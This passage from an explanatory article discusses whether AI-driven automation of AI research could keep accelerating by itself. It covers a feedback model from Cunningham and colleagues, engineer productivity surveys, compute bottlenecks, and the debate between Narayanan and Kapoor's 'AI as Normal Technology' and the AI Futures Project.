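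Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as the measure of ability. In their model, better AI adds to research effort, more effort produces more efficient methods, and more efficient methods produce better AI. Progress accelerates by itself if:

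return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last factor at 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points and a doubling adds about 4.5. The condition then holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

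The estimate of how close this is starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The model they were using was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, which is 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when nobody had shown a clear productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, each point leads to a little under 0.6 of another, which leads to about 0.3 more, so the effect shrinks with each step.

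The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and faster engineers do not make experiments run faster. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also warns that such staff surveys are hard to calibrate.

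But an average over 16 points can also hide a different gain per point among the latest ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). The estimate is therefore weak evidence that a runaway process has not begun, and even weaker evidence that one won't begin next year.

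An acceleration could also start and then stall. If training a model has two necessary steps that each use half the computing, AI that eliminates the computing needed for one only doubles efficiency. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun fit this pattern, as they tended to find easy gains and then get stuck. Chips are another limit, because if many efficiency gains appear only in ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, automated researchers could produce better methods faster than anyone could build the computers to use them.

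### A normal technology, or an exception

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, however well it scores on tests. They compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their work around it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that people are already adopting AI unusually fast, and that automated research would break the historical pattern.

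Part of this disagreement is about what counts as spreading. In the comments on the reply, one reader argued that chatbot use matters less than how long AI agents take to control real processes once suitable agents exist. The reader still had to sign some documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved began using email. Another reader pointed out that the reply's figure of 76 percent of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions came from a sample of doctors who already used such tools.

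They also disagree about how far ability can exceed the human level. A defender of the reply argued that if people were near a natural limit, the best minds would cluster just below it, whereas larger populations keep producing more exceptional people. A critic answered that Euler, Gauss and Einstein seem roughly equal in ability, although the population grew several times over between them. A third reader thought this showed only that the human pelvis limits the size of the brain, a limit machines don't have.

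CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, records that some of the specialists taking part saw automated research as a possible source of major strategic surprise, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Weak economic effects today are consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them because institutions change slowly, and the AI Futures Project can accept them because it expects the largest effects to come after AI has taken over AI research. That research can speed up inside a few companies even if hospitals and banks haven't changed. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, it can even speed up with little effect on the wider economy if AI improves mainly at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

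The most useful evidence would be a period in which AI improves clearly faster than growth in chips and staff can explain, along with a record of what happens outside the AI companies. If no such period comes even when AI leads most of the research, the AI Futures Project's exception has not appeared. If one comes and useful output elsewhere soon accelerates too, the expectation of slow spread is wrong. If research accelerates but output elsewhere does not, the AI Futures Project is right about research and the expectation of slow spread is also right.

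One can already look for the second half of this in the coding data by checking whether more of the gain in code reaches users with each generation of tools. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, so the gain in releases was a little over a quarter of the gain in commits. With all three kinds of tool, the gain in releases was a sixth of the gain in commits. The share also fell on a logarithmic scale, though by less, from 31 to 25 percent.
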